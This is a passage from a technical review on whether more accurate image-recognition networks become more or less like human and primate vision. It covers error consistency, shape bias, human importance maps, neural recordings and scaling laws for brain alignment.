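Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

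Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the two are both right or both wrong on 74 images, κ is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. If that happens on only 64 images, κ is about 0.05. The highest possible κ here is about 0.74, because observers with different accuracies must disagree on some images. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who labels a blurred cat a dog and a network that labels it a boat count as agreeing.

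Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Some test pictures were cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. On these, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, slightly lower than the 0.080 for AlexNet. The networks agreed with each other more than people did. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, their errors tended to be less humanlike, though only two people supplied the data for that test.

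### Distorted images and larger training sets

The outlook improved somewhat a year later, when researchers tested networks trained on much larger datasets. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 judgments from 90 people in a laboratory. The images came from 17 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added blur or noise. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers then tested 52 networks on the same images. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the datasets, but error consistency improved much less evenly.

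| Network | Training images | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (101-layer ResNet) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
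| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

Networks trained on more than the standard ImageNet images had significantly higher error consistency with people on average. But this analysis put all the larger datasets into one group, so it does not show that alignment keeps rising as data grows. BiT-M had higher error consistency than SWSL, although it was trained on far fewer images. Noisy Student was the most accurate network on distorted images, but its errors were about as unlike people's as AlexNet's were.

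Size alone did not seem to help either. In each of the survey's three pairs of BiT-M networks with the same depth and training data, the wider network had lower error consistency. Among ResNets trained on ImageNet, the score rose slightly from 0.201 at 18 layers to 0.208 at 50, then fell to 0.190 at 152. These differences are small, and properly separating the effects of size and data requires controlled training runs, such as those behind a later scaling law for behavioural alignment.

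The average over 17 datasets also combines two different patterns. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate than networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, the best networks were more accurate than people, and more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. This may be partly because a network that has passed human accuracy can improve only by correctly classifying more of the images that people get wrong.

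CLIP's lead is hard to explain. Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this produced no clear improvement. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did badly on distorted images, so the image-text objective was not enough by itself. They found that the objective and architecture mattered in combination.

### Shape and texture

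Cue-conflict images also show whether an observer classifies by shape or by texture. *Shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network gives 30 answers that match the shape, 70 that match the texture and 20 that match neither, its shape bias is 30%, because the last 20 do not count.

People's shape bias is about 96%, while many networks score between 20% and 30%. Geirhos and colleagues found a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in most standard convolutional networks. They also found that ResNet-50's shape bias rose with the strength of its adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. This training also raised error consistency from 0.178 to 0.240, even though accuracy on distorted images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

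A much larger network had the highest score of that period. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a transformer trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. A version fine-tuned on higher-resolution images also had the highest error consistency recorded on the 17 datasets at the time. Yet the same model, adapted to small images, had the lowest, and so least humanlike, score of any network on the test of distorted patches that Kumar and colleagues used.

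Some later studies question what shape bias measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in cue-conflict images also includes colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found images whose supposed texture contained recognisable parts of an object.

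*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it only on the object. This raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. A score that measured how well a network represents shape should have changed little, so shape bias depends partly on how the network handles the background. The gap between 30% and 96% therefore probably exaggerates how differently networks and people use shape.

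A high shape bias does not require billions of images either. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used datasets of at most about 1.5 million images and changed the training to imitate how human vision develops. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), language guidance shifted the bias of small networks from texture towards shape.

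### Newer models and harder images

The 2021 results are also dated because sketches, blur and noise, which were unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, are common in images collected from the web. A network that handles them well may simply have seen many examples. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur online, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures and another that covers it with stickers.

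The study tested 58 vision models and ran a laboratory experiment in which 19 people made 11,400 judgments. It also measured the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models, on a subset of the images. The best models matched the best people on mosaics and two other distortions, although people beat every model on the most severe version of one of these three. On the remaining three distortions, including stickers, the best model was far more accurate than the best person.

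Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that vision models have become better without becoming more humanlike, and that higher performance now indicates less humanlike vision. The data fit the first conclusion reasonably well, but the range alone does not support the second because it does not show whether the most accurate models were near the top or the bottom.

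Li and colleagues also trained one large transformer on the new distortions, to check that the images were still recognisable. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The images evidently contained a lot of information that the transformer had not used before this training. Li and colleagues suspect that much of it is cues that people would not use.

How humanlike a model's errors are also depends on how difficult the images are for people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 images, grouping the distortions by how far each lowered human accuracy and leaving out those that reduced people to guessing. They used both error consistency and misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label.

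Image-text models such as CLIP and BLIP had the most consistently humanlike errors. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear images. On very difficult images, the transformers' errors were more humanlike, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

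Small differences in such rankings may not be meaningful. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for the 30 highest-scoring models on Brain-Score's version of this test and argues that any benchmark that ranks models should report them. A CLIP-trained vision transformer again scored highest.

These studies mostly cover models that are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Some evidence on newer kinds of model comes from a different task, describing what is happening in a picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that on a difficult set of scenes, older captioning models produced worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while multimodal language models produced descriptions similar to people's. Equally good descriptions can still contain different mistakes,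 so this does not settle whether the newer models fail on the same images as people.

### Human and model importance maps

Researchers built an online game called ClickMe to find out which parts of an image people use to recognise objects. A player sees a photograph of an object and marks the parts that seem most useful for recognising it. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and the player's partner, a neural network called VGG16, tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Combining many players' choices gives a map of how likely people are to mark each pixel. The dataset covers 196,499 ImageNet images. An earlier game, Clicktionary, paired two human players but covered only 200 images.

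Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with maps from 84 networks. A network's map comes from its gradient, the rate at which its score for a category changes when a pixel changes slightly:

φ(x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the network's score and φ(x) is the map. A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. For each image, Fel and colleagues ranked the pixels in both maps and correlated the rankings. They divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. An average correlation of 0.25 would give an alignment score of about 38%.

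DenseNet121 had the highest alignment score of any network with ordinary training. Among more accurate networks, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the survey, at 85.8%, but its alignment score was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which has an ImageNet accuracy of 63%. People concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

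The scores were low in absolute terms too. Players often marked the middle of the picture, so Fel and colleagues used the average human map as a prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this baseline. The decline with accuracy also appeared with the Clicktionary maps, which makes it less likely to result from ClickMe players choosing features to suit their neural-network partner.

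In 2025, Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger, newer set of networks, using gradients smoothed to reduce noise. Alignment again rose with accuracy and then fell. It was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

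Linsley and colleagues attribute the decline to scaling networks up to human-level accuracy, but their analysis gives this only limited support. Alignment was related to training data and training method among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. This doesn't show that greater size or more data causes the decline.

Fel and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the decline. The best networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, or they may rely on accidental regularities in it, such as an object usually appearing against the same background. They consider the second at least as likely. Greater accuracy does not have to bring this decline, since networks that they trained directly on human maps became both more accurate and more humanlike.

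### How errors can match when image regions do not

Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' errors have come to resemble people's, even though the maps of the image regions they rely on have become less like people's. Both can be true because error consistency records only whether each answer was right. For example, a person might recognise a duck on a pond from its head and bill, while a network relies mostly on the water. Both label the clear photograph correctly, and both fail when heavy blur hides the bill and makes the water look like grass. They agree on both images, although they used different parts of the picture.

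Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two observers share a strategy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that give identical results by different steps. Xu and colleagues add that shape and texture often go together in real images, so observers who rely on different cues can reach the same answers. They also found that when distortion is moderate, people's errors depend more on the image than on the person. Some images become ambiguous for almost anyone, and a network with an unusual strategy could fail on them too.

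The error tests mostly use distorted pictures, while the importance maps come from ordinary photographs. A network may have to classify a silhouette by its shape, because the image contains little else, but it may still rely on the background in a photograph.

The two trends also conflict less than they seem to. More data raised error consistency on average, but higher accuracy alone often did not, as the result for Noisy Student shows. Adversarial training improved both error consistency and shape bias, and an adversarially trained network had the most humanlike map in 2025. These results suggest that some changes to training make a network more humanlike on both kinds of test, but that these are often not the changes that raise ImageNet accuracy.

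### Whether gradient maps can be trusted

The decline in humanlike maps could also be an artifact of how the maps are made. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing a whole region. If a network already assigns "dog" a probability near 1, small changes to the dog's face might barely affect that probability, even if the network could not recognise the dog without the face. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which convincing-looking maps failed to reflect what a network had learned. Gradients are also noisy, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether the noise reflects real features of the network or the limits of the method.

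Noise that affected every network equally would lower all the scores without creating a trend. A distortion that affects accurate networks more would be a more serious problem, and there are some signs of one. Gradient-based maps of the 22-billion-parameter transformer show the grid of patches it divides an image into, with lower sensitivity near the edges of each patch. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found patterns in gradient maps that seemed to follow the internal windows of another transformer, but reported this as an observation without measuring it. Human maps have no such grid. If transformers are more common among the most accurate networks, those networks' maps could match human maps less well for reasons unrelated to the image regions they rely on.

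The peak in the 2025 results raises a similar doubt. Geirhos and colleagues mention that adversarial training is known to make a network's gradients more meaningful to people. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 may use more humanlike features or may just have a cleaner map, and the correlation is consistent with both.

Linsley and colleagues found the decline even with smoothed gradients, so pixel-level noise is unlikely to explain it. However, smoothing would not correct a map that highlights the wrong region.

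The other reply comes from an experiment that did not use network gradients. Fel and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures in which only part of the object was visible against scrambled noise. The visible part ranged from 1% to 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found important. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. The researchers gave the networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Again, more accurate networks tended to match people less well.

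This is the best evidence that the decline is real, but the test may partly measure how well a network handles unfamiliar images, because ImageNet contains nothing like these pictures of fragments on noise. BagNet33 matched people most closely, which is surprising because it was designed to recognise objects from small local patches.

A decline among ImageNet classifiers therefore seems likely, but its size and the accuracy at which it begins are much less certain. There is hardly any evidence either way for the largest commercial models, because computing a gradient requires a model's internal values, which developers do not usually release. Outside researchers could still test those models by hiding parts of an image and recording how the answers change.

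## Surveys of existing models: recordings from visual cortex

Recordings from visual cortex can also test whether accurate networks have drifted away from biological vision, without relying on gradient maps. Among the most accurate networks, further gains on ImageNet now improve neural alignment little or not at all. It is less clear whether these networks align less well than their predecessors. Linsley and colleagues report that they do, based on macaque neurons, while more recent work on monkey and human data shows scores levelling off. Surveys of human brain scans suggest that the images a network learned from affect alignment more than its architecture or objective.

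### The turn at 70% on Brain-Score

In 2023, Linsley and colleagues used scores from the Brain-Score website for 104 networks on three sets of recordings from monkey IT cortex, each made with different pictures. In all three sets, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy were worse at predicting the neurons' responses than some less accurate networks.

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues reported that networks improved as models of inferior temporal (IT) cortex up to about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where they explained about half of the variance in its responses. Networks with higher accuracy scored worse. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported a plateau at about that accuracy in 2018, so the new claim is that scores fall beyond it instead of levelling off.

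The size of the decline is hard to judge because the trend lines follow only the Pareto frontier, meaning the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural prediction. Such a line has to slope down as accuracy rises. Suppose three networks have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 85% and neural scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.48. The 85% network beats the 80% network on both measures, so the 80% network is not on the frontier. The line falls from 0.50 to 0.48, even though the score rose between the two most accurate networks.

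The frontier shows that no highly accurate network matches the best neural scores, but it would slope down even if accuracy and neural prediction were unrelated. Higher accuracy generally goes with worse neural prediction only if the networks below the frontier follow the same trend.

Brain-Score also accepts submissions under pseudonyms, and Linsley and colleagues note that the origin of the networks submitted this way is unknown. Some entrants design networks to predict neural responses. The network at the turning point, VOneGRCNN-52e-full, comes from a workshop paper on improving neural prediction with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network. Specialised networks like this can raise the best scores at moderate accuracy, which makes ordinary networks of higher accuracy look worse by comparison.

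### 135 networks and neurons in face-selective areas

Linsley and colleagues used another team's recordings from two macaques. The electrodes picked up 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in the other, all in areas of IT that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but they appeared in many positions (256 for the first monkey and 49 for the second) while the monkey looked at a fixed dot. Each shift placed a different part of the picture in the region the neurons respond to, so the recordings map how strongly each part of a picture drives a neuron.

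The survey covered 135 networks: 62 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, 25 vision transformers, 23 networks trained on additional data, 15 trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes, and 10 self-supervised networks. Linsley and colleagues divided each network's activity into patches that matched the positions in the experiment. They used Brain-Score's regression method to fit this activity to the neurons' recorded activity, then predicted the map for a photograph they had left out of the fitting. Each network's score was its best layer's rank correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by a noise ceiling.

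Again, prediction worsened as ImageNet accuracy rose, in both monkeys. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. That lack of benefit from ten more points of accuracy is consistent with a plateau as well as a decline. The evidence for a decline comes from the plot of all 135 networks, where Linsley and colleagues again emphasise the frontier. Self-supervision and adversarial training made no difference.

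The maps suggest a reason. The neurons responded to faces, other objects, and things that usually appear with a face, but the best-fitting units in the large ResNet responded strongly to the background. The human importance maps had suggested much the same about accurate networks. These maps do not involve gradients, since they show predicted neural activity at each position. Networks trained to rely on the same image regions as people predicted the neurons better, so the problem seems to lie more in training than in architecture.

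### How far the face-area data can be trusted

Fourteen photographs per monkey is a very small sample. Moving them around produced many more responses, but neighbouring positions show overlapping parts of the same picture, so these responses are far from independent. A network could do well or badly because of a few unusual photographs.

The choice of neurons is another concern, because ImageNet has no category for faces or people, and a network could therefore improve at classification without representing faces any better. Linsley and colleagues reply that many ImageNet photographs contain faces, that the recorded neurons also respond to things other than faces, and that Brain-Score's recordings from object-selective neurons show the same trade-off. The last point is the most persuasive, although the Brain-Score comparison has the problems described above.

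The noise ceiling is also unusual. The experiment did not repeat a picture at the same position, so the researchers could not measure how consistently a neuron responded to it. Instead, they used the neuron's highest correlation with any other recorded neuron. This estimate could be too low if the two neurons respond to different things, or too high if they share noise. But every network is scored against the same ceiling, so an error in it would probably change the general level of the scores more than the trend.

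The photographs look more like ImageNet than Brain-Score's standard pictures do, which show rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds. Accurate networks might predict responses to the rendered pictures badly because they look so different from ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell each set of pictures from ImageNet photographs, using samples of the same size. The classifier was right 98.7% of the time for the rendered objects, but only 56.5% of the time for the 28 photographs, which was not significantly better than chance. Unfamiliar pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the decline on the photographs.

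### Networks from a standard library

To avoid the problem of unknown submissions, Linsley and colleagues also measured the neural alignment of the several hundred networks they had compared with people on ImageNet. These networks came from TIMM, a public library of vision models, and all had standard implementations and were last trained on ImageNet.

The turning point in this set was TResNet, a variant of ResNet designed to run efficiently on graphics processors. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals when they measured accuracy on the original ImageNet and on harder versions of it. However, it is unclear which recordings they used, because the figure caption cites the face-area data and part of the text cites the rendered-object data.

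They then divided the networks by accuracy, at TResNet, and used analysis of variance to estimate how much each feature of a network contributed to its neural alignment. The features included the number of layers and parameters, the size of the input image, the type of architecture, and whether training had included internet-scale images or captions. Among the less accurate networks, alignment was significantly related to ImageNet accuracy and to the size of the training set. Among the more accurate networks, no design feature explained the differences in alignment.

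Linsley and colleagues conclude that the most accurate networks use strategies unrelated to those that govern primate vision. Their analysis doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because if the accurate networks all have similar scores, there is little variation for any feature to explain. The result also counts against the idea that size itself causes the decline. If it did, larger networks within the accurate group should have scored worse than smaller ones.

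### A decline on a different measure

Some of the clearest evidence for a decline comes from a different group using another measure. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue that most measures count everything a network or brain area represents, including details that do not help to recognise the object. Their measure keeps only the information that distinguishes categories.

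To compare cars and planes, for example, Qian and colleagues first reduce a network's activity to 25 dimensions, then find the direction that best separates the two categories. Each picture has a position along this direction, and a car that looks slightly like a plane lies closer to the planes. The researchers do the same with a monkey's neurons. If the cars that lie closer to the planes for the network also do so for the monkey, the two sets of positions correlate. They calculate this correlation within each category, for every pair of categories, and take the average.

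Noise in either set of positions would lower the correlation, so they correct for it:

ρ = r_cross / √(r_A × r_B)

r_cross is the correlation between the monkey and the network. To get r_A and r_B, the researchers split the monkey's neurons and the network's units each in half and measure how well the two halves agree. If r_cross is 0.20 and the halves agree at 0.5 for the monkey and 0.8 for the network, the corrected value is 0.20 / √0.4, or about 0.32.

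They applied this to 3,200 pictures of rendered objects, using 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two macaques. Brain-Score's original IT test is based on these recordings. The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57, while 43 networks trained on ImageNet correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. More accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between similarity and ImageNet accuracy.

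The figure covers all 43 networks in the sample, so it avoids the problem with the frontier. The networks were all trained on the same images, so differences in training data cannot explain the figure. Larger datasets did not help either. Thirteen networks trained on more data, including CLIP and Noisy Student, averaged 0.24. Nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27.

But the decline is small next to the gap between networks and monkeys. The standard deviation among the 43 networks was only 0.05, while the average network scored 0.28 below the correlation between the two monkeys. The decline may also be partly due to the choice of layer. Qian and colleagues used each network's next-to-last layer, whereas Brain-Score uses whichever layer predicts the neurons best. The next-to-last layer of a very accurate network may be closely tailored to ImageNet's 1,000 categories, even if an earlier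 layer still resembles IT.

### Small differences and signs of a plateau

Brain-Score's usual measure, linear predictivity, separates trained networks only slightly. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) reports that the scores of very different architectures on Brain-Score's monkey data had a standard deviation below 0.03. A change of a few hundredths could therefore alter a network's rank considerably without indicating much about its similarity to the brain. The measure can still detect some differences, as networks with built-in properties of real V1 neurons scored significantly higher than the rest in V1.

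The most recent large comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), used eight datasets, including the rendered-object recordings that Qian and colleagues analysed. Most of its networks came from a collection trained specifically to study scale, and alignment in that collection rose and then levelled off. It also tested 12 existing networks from TIMM that were not used to fit the trend. These had between 86 million and 846 million parameters and were trained on 1.3 million to 2.2 billion images.

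The 12 networks followed the curves that Gokce and colleagues had fitted to the others. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar levels of alignment despite large differences in size and training data. These results are hard to reconcile with a steep decline at the top, but a sample of 12 networks could easily be too small to reveal a shallow one. The fitted curves could not have shown a decline, because their formula only allows them to rise towards a limit.

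Three other models also had fairly similar overall alignment: an adversarially trained ResNet-152, the video model V-JEPA 2, and Qwen3-VL, a small model that handles both images and text. Qwen3-VL did best on human fMRI, where many of the recorded areas are at higher levels of the visual system. The ResNet did best on the monkey recordings and also outperformed a version without adversarial training.

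That last result seems to contradict the findings of Linsley's and Qian's groups, who saw no benefit from adversarial training. The brain areas studied may explain the difference. Gokce and colleagues found the advantage mainly in datasets dominated by early visual areas, while the other two groups recorded from IT or from both V4 and IT.

### Matched comparisons with human brain scans

As with similarity judgments, a ranking of public networks by accuracy cannot easily show why one predicts the brain better than another. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues therefore chose 224 networks that let them compare one property at a time, and tested how well each predicted human fMRI responses.

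In one comparison that kept other factors the same, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well. The training objective also made little difference. Contrastive networks that learned only from images did about as well as image-text networks. Demircan and colleagues had found that training with captions clearly helped networks predict people's choices on learning tasks, so a property that improves behavioural alignment does not necessarily improve neural alignment.

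The images a network was trained on had the largest and most consistent effect on how brainlike it was. The kind of images mattered, but there was little sign that using more of them helped. According to Qian and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version of the study, moving from standard ImageNet to the much larger ImageNet-21K brought no significant improvement. Networks trained on photographs of objects did much better than those trained only on places or only on faces.

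Training only on faces is an extreme case, however. It shows that a narrow set of images can make a network less brainlike, but not that more varied images will keep making a network already trained on ImageNet more brainlike.

Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted brain responses equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed. They suspect that the standard methods for linking networks to brains are too flexible, so very different representations can get the same score. If so, real differences between architectures or between objectives may not show up in the scores, although the effect of training images was large enough to be seen anyway.

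An earlier survey, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* by Conwell, Prince and colleagues, compared 72 networks with fMRI responses from 16 regions of the human visual system. Architecture again mattered very little, even for networks without convolution, but the training task had clear effects. Networks trained to categorise images and self-supervised networks predicted the brain responses better than those trained on other tasks. The two surveys differ somewhat on objectives, but they are compatible if most objectives that teach a network to distinguish objects work about equally well and other tasks work less well.

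### Monkey neurons and human scans

The studies by Linsley's and Conwell's groups differ in almost every part of their design, including the species. Research on object recognition usually uses macaques as a stand-in for people, but Qian and colleagues point out that pictures of chairs or boats may not mean the same to a monkey as to a person. Human data do not always support the more optimistic view, though. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Sartzetaki and colleagues of people watching videos, in which more complex models were less similar to human brain activity.

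The recordings also differ, since Linsley and colleagues used electrodes and Conwell and colleagues used fMRI. The datasets that Gokce and colleagues used show how much the recording method affects the quality and quantity of the data.

| Dataset | Source of recordings | Number of pictures | Average noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects, used by Brain-Score | Electrodes in V4 and IT, 2 macaques | 3,200 | 0.87 |
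| THINGS photographs, monkey version | Electrodes in V1, V4 and IT, 2 macaques | 22,248 | 0.98 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | fMRI, 8 people | about 70,000 in total | 0.55 |
| THINGS photographs, human version | fMRI, 3 people | 8,640 | 0.51 |

Monkey recordings are much less noisy than human scans, so small differences between networks are easier to detect. But they usually come from only two animals and a small part of cortex, and the older ones used artificial pictures. A result from two monkeys and 28 photographs might not hold more widely. Human scans cover far more of the visual system, and in these datasets each person saw thousands of photographs, but averaging over many areas could hide a decline confined to a few dozen IT neurons. The monkey version of the THINGS recordings combines low noise with many natural photographs, and on those data Gokce and colleagues found a plateau.

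The choice of networks matters at least as much. Linsley and colleagues collected as many public networks as they could and examined how neural alignment had changed as accuracy rose, while Conwell and colleagues selected networks to isolate the effect of particular properties. A decline across public networks could come from training methods that spread as accuracy improved, and a matched comparison of architectures would not reveal that decline.

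Linsley and colleagues found that the diversity of training data explained none of the differences among accurate networks, whereas Conwell and colleagues found that training images had the largest effect. Every network Linsley and colleagues analyzed had trained on ImageNet at some stage, so all of them had seen ordinary objects. Conwell and colleagues included networks that had seen only places or only faces. Both results would make sense if a network needs a broad range of object photographs to resemble visual cortex, but gains little from additional images after that.

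## Controlled training experiments: size, amount of data and type of image

If a network needs a broad range of photographs but gains little from additional ones, its neural alignment should rise with the amount of training data and then level off. Surveys of public networks cannot test this properly, because those networks differ in too many ways at once. Researchers can instead train networks from scratch and change one thing at a time. If two networks differ only in their training images, a consistent difference in alignment must come from those images.

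Two groups have run large controlled training experiments. A group at EPFL, a Swiss university, trained hundreds of networks on up to about 1.5 million labelled images and found that neural alignment levels off, while behavioural alignment on an object-recognition test keeps rising slowly. A group at Meta trained a few much larger networks without labels, on up to 1.7 billion images, and found that each larger network predicted brain scans better than the one before. The improvements in the Meta study were small and shrank as the networks grew, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

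### More than 600 networks

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks. They used AlexNet, ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, vision transformers and CORnet-S, a biologically inspired network with recurrent connections. They also made 33 altered versions of ResNet-18, changing the width of 22 to between one-sixteenth and four times the original and changing the depth of the other 11.

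Gokce and Schrimpf trained each network in the main experiment on images from either ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories that its creators chose to reflect the objects that matter to people. They drew subsets from each collection with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. They repeated the runs with 1, 10 and 100 images per category using three random seeds, to see how much the results depended on chance.

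The researchers then scored every network on five Brain-Score tests. Two measure how well a network linearly predicts the responses of 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, which an earlier team recorded while macaques looked at textures. Another two use the V4 and IT recordings from the original Brain-Score. The last is behavioural and compares a network's pattern of object confusions with people's on 240 images. The networks had not learned these object categories, so the researchers first trained a simple classifier on top of each one, using 2,160 other labelled images. They divided all scores by the noise ceiling, so the best possible score is 1.

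The researchers used the same recordings to choose the best layer for each area and to score the network, which could inflate the results. So they also checked a range of networks against data that Brain-Score keeps private. The private and public scores agreed closely, with R² above 0.95 on every test.

### The fitted laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a score changes with scale. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted one to neural alignment and one to behavioural alignment:

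neural: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

S is the alignment score and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10^13. The first number in each formula is the limit, the predicted score with unlimited compute. The second term is the remaining gap, and its exponent determines how quickly the gap shrinks as C grows.

For a network trained with 10^19 operations, C is 10^6. Then C^(−0.16) is 10^(−0.96), or about 0.11. Multiplying by 0.55 gives a gap of 0.06, so the predicted neural score is 0.42. The same steps give the other values:

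| Operations used in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Neural alignment rises by only 0.04 when compute increases a thousandfold, from 10^19 to 10^22 operations. Unlimited compute would add another 0.02. Behavioural alignment rises by about 0.21 over the same range and is still far from its limit.

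Behavioural alignment has a higher limit than neural alignment but approaches it much more slowly as compute increases. Halving the distance to the limit requires multiplying compute by about 76 for neural alignment and by about 100,000 for behavioural alignment.

The last row of the table is probably well beyond the networks behind the fit. Gokce and colleagues' 2026 study gives figures of about 2 × 10^15 operations for passing 1.4 million images once through AlexNet and about 1.7 × 10^17 for the largest vision transformer. Training adds a backward pass, which roughly triples the number of operations, and repeats the whole process many times. A hundred repetitions would take about 6 × 10^17 operations for AlexNet and 5 × 10^19 for the transformer.

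### How far to trust the behavioural law

Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that scaling current architectures and datasets might be enough to match human behaviour in basic object recognition, but their formula makes this look impractical. A behavioural score of 0.9 leaves a gap of 0.1, which requires C^0.06 to equal 14. C would then be about 10^19, or roughly 10^32 operations, which is ten trillion times the 10^19 operations in the table's middle row.

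This long extrapolation is also very sensitive to the exponent. Values of 0.055 and 0.065 both round to about 0.06, but with the rest of the formula unchanged, the requirement would be about 10^34 operations with the first and 10^31 with the second. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The behavioural formula also fails at the low end, where it gives negative scores below about 3 × 10^15 operations.

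The behavioural curve's limit of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1 is the highest limit the fitting method allows. The scores showed no clear sign of levelling off in the range tested, but most networks scored below 0.5, so a plateau at 0.8, for example, might not be visible yet. In the original Brain-Score study, the link between accuracy and behavioural alignment seemed to weaken among the most accurate networks, which is some reason to expect a plateau.

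Gokce and Schrimpf also tested larger networks, using 94 public ones that included CLIP and DINOv2. In this group, networks with extensive pretraining had higher behavioural alignment, while neural alignment again levelled off. This supports the general pattern, but as usual with public networks, it is unclear which of the differences between them matters.

The behavioural result also covers only one kind of behaviour. A network that cannot recognise objects cannot confuse them in a humanlike way, and every network in the study had a behavioural score near zero before training, so it is unsurprising that this score rose closely with classification accuracy. The result does not show that scaling would bring networks closer to people in the image regions they rely on or in their similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that alignment with people's similarity judgments was almost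 unrelated to accuracy.

### The plateau in other recordings

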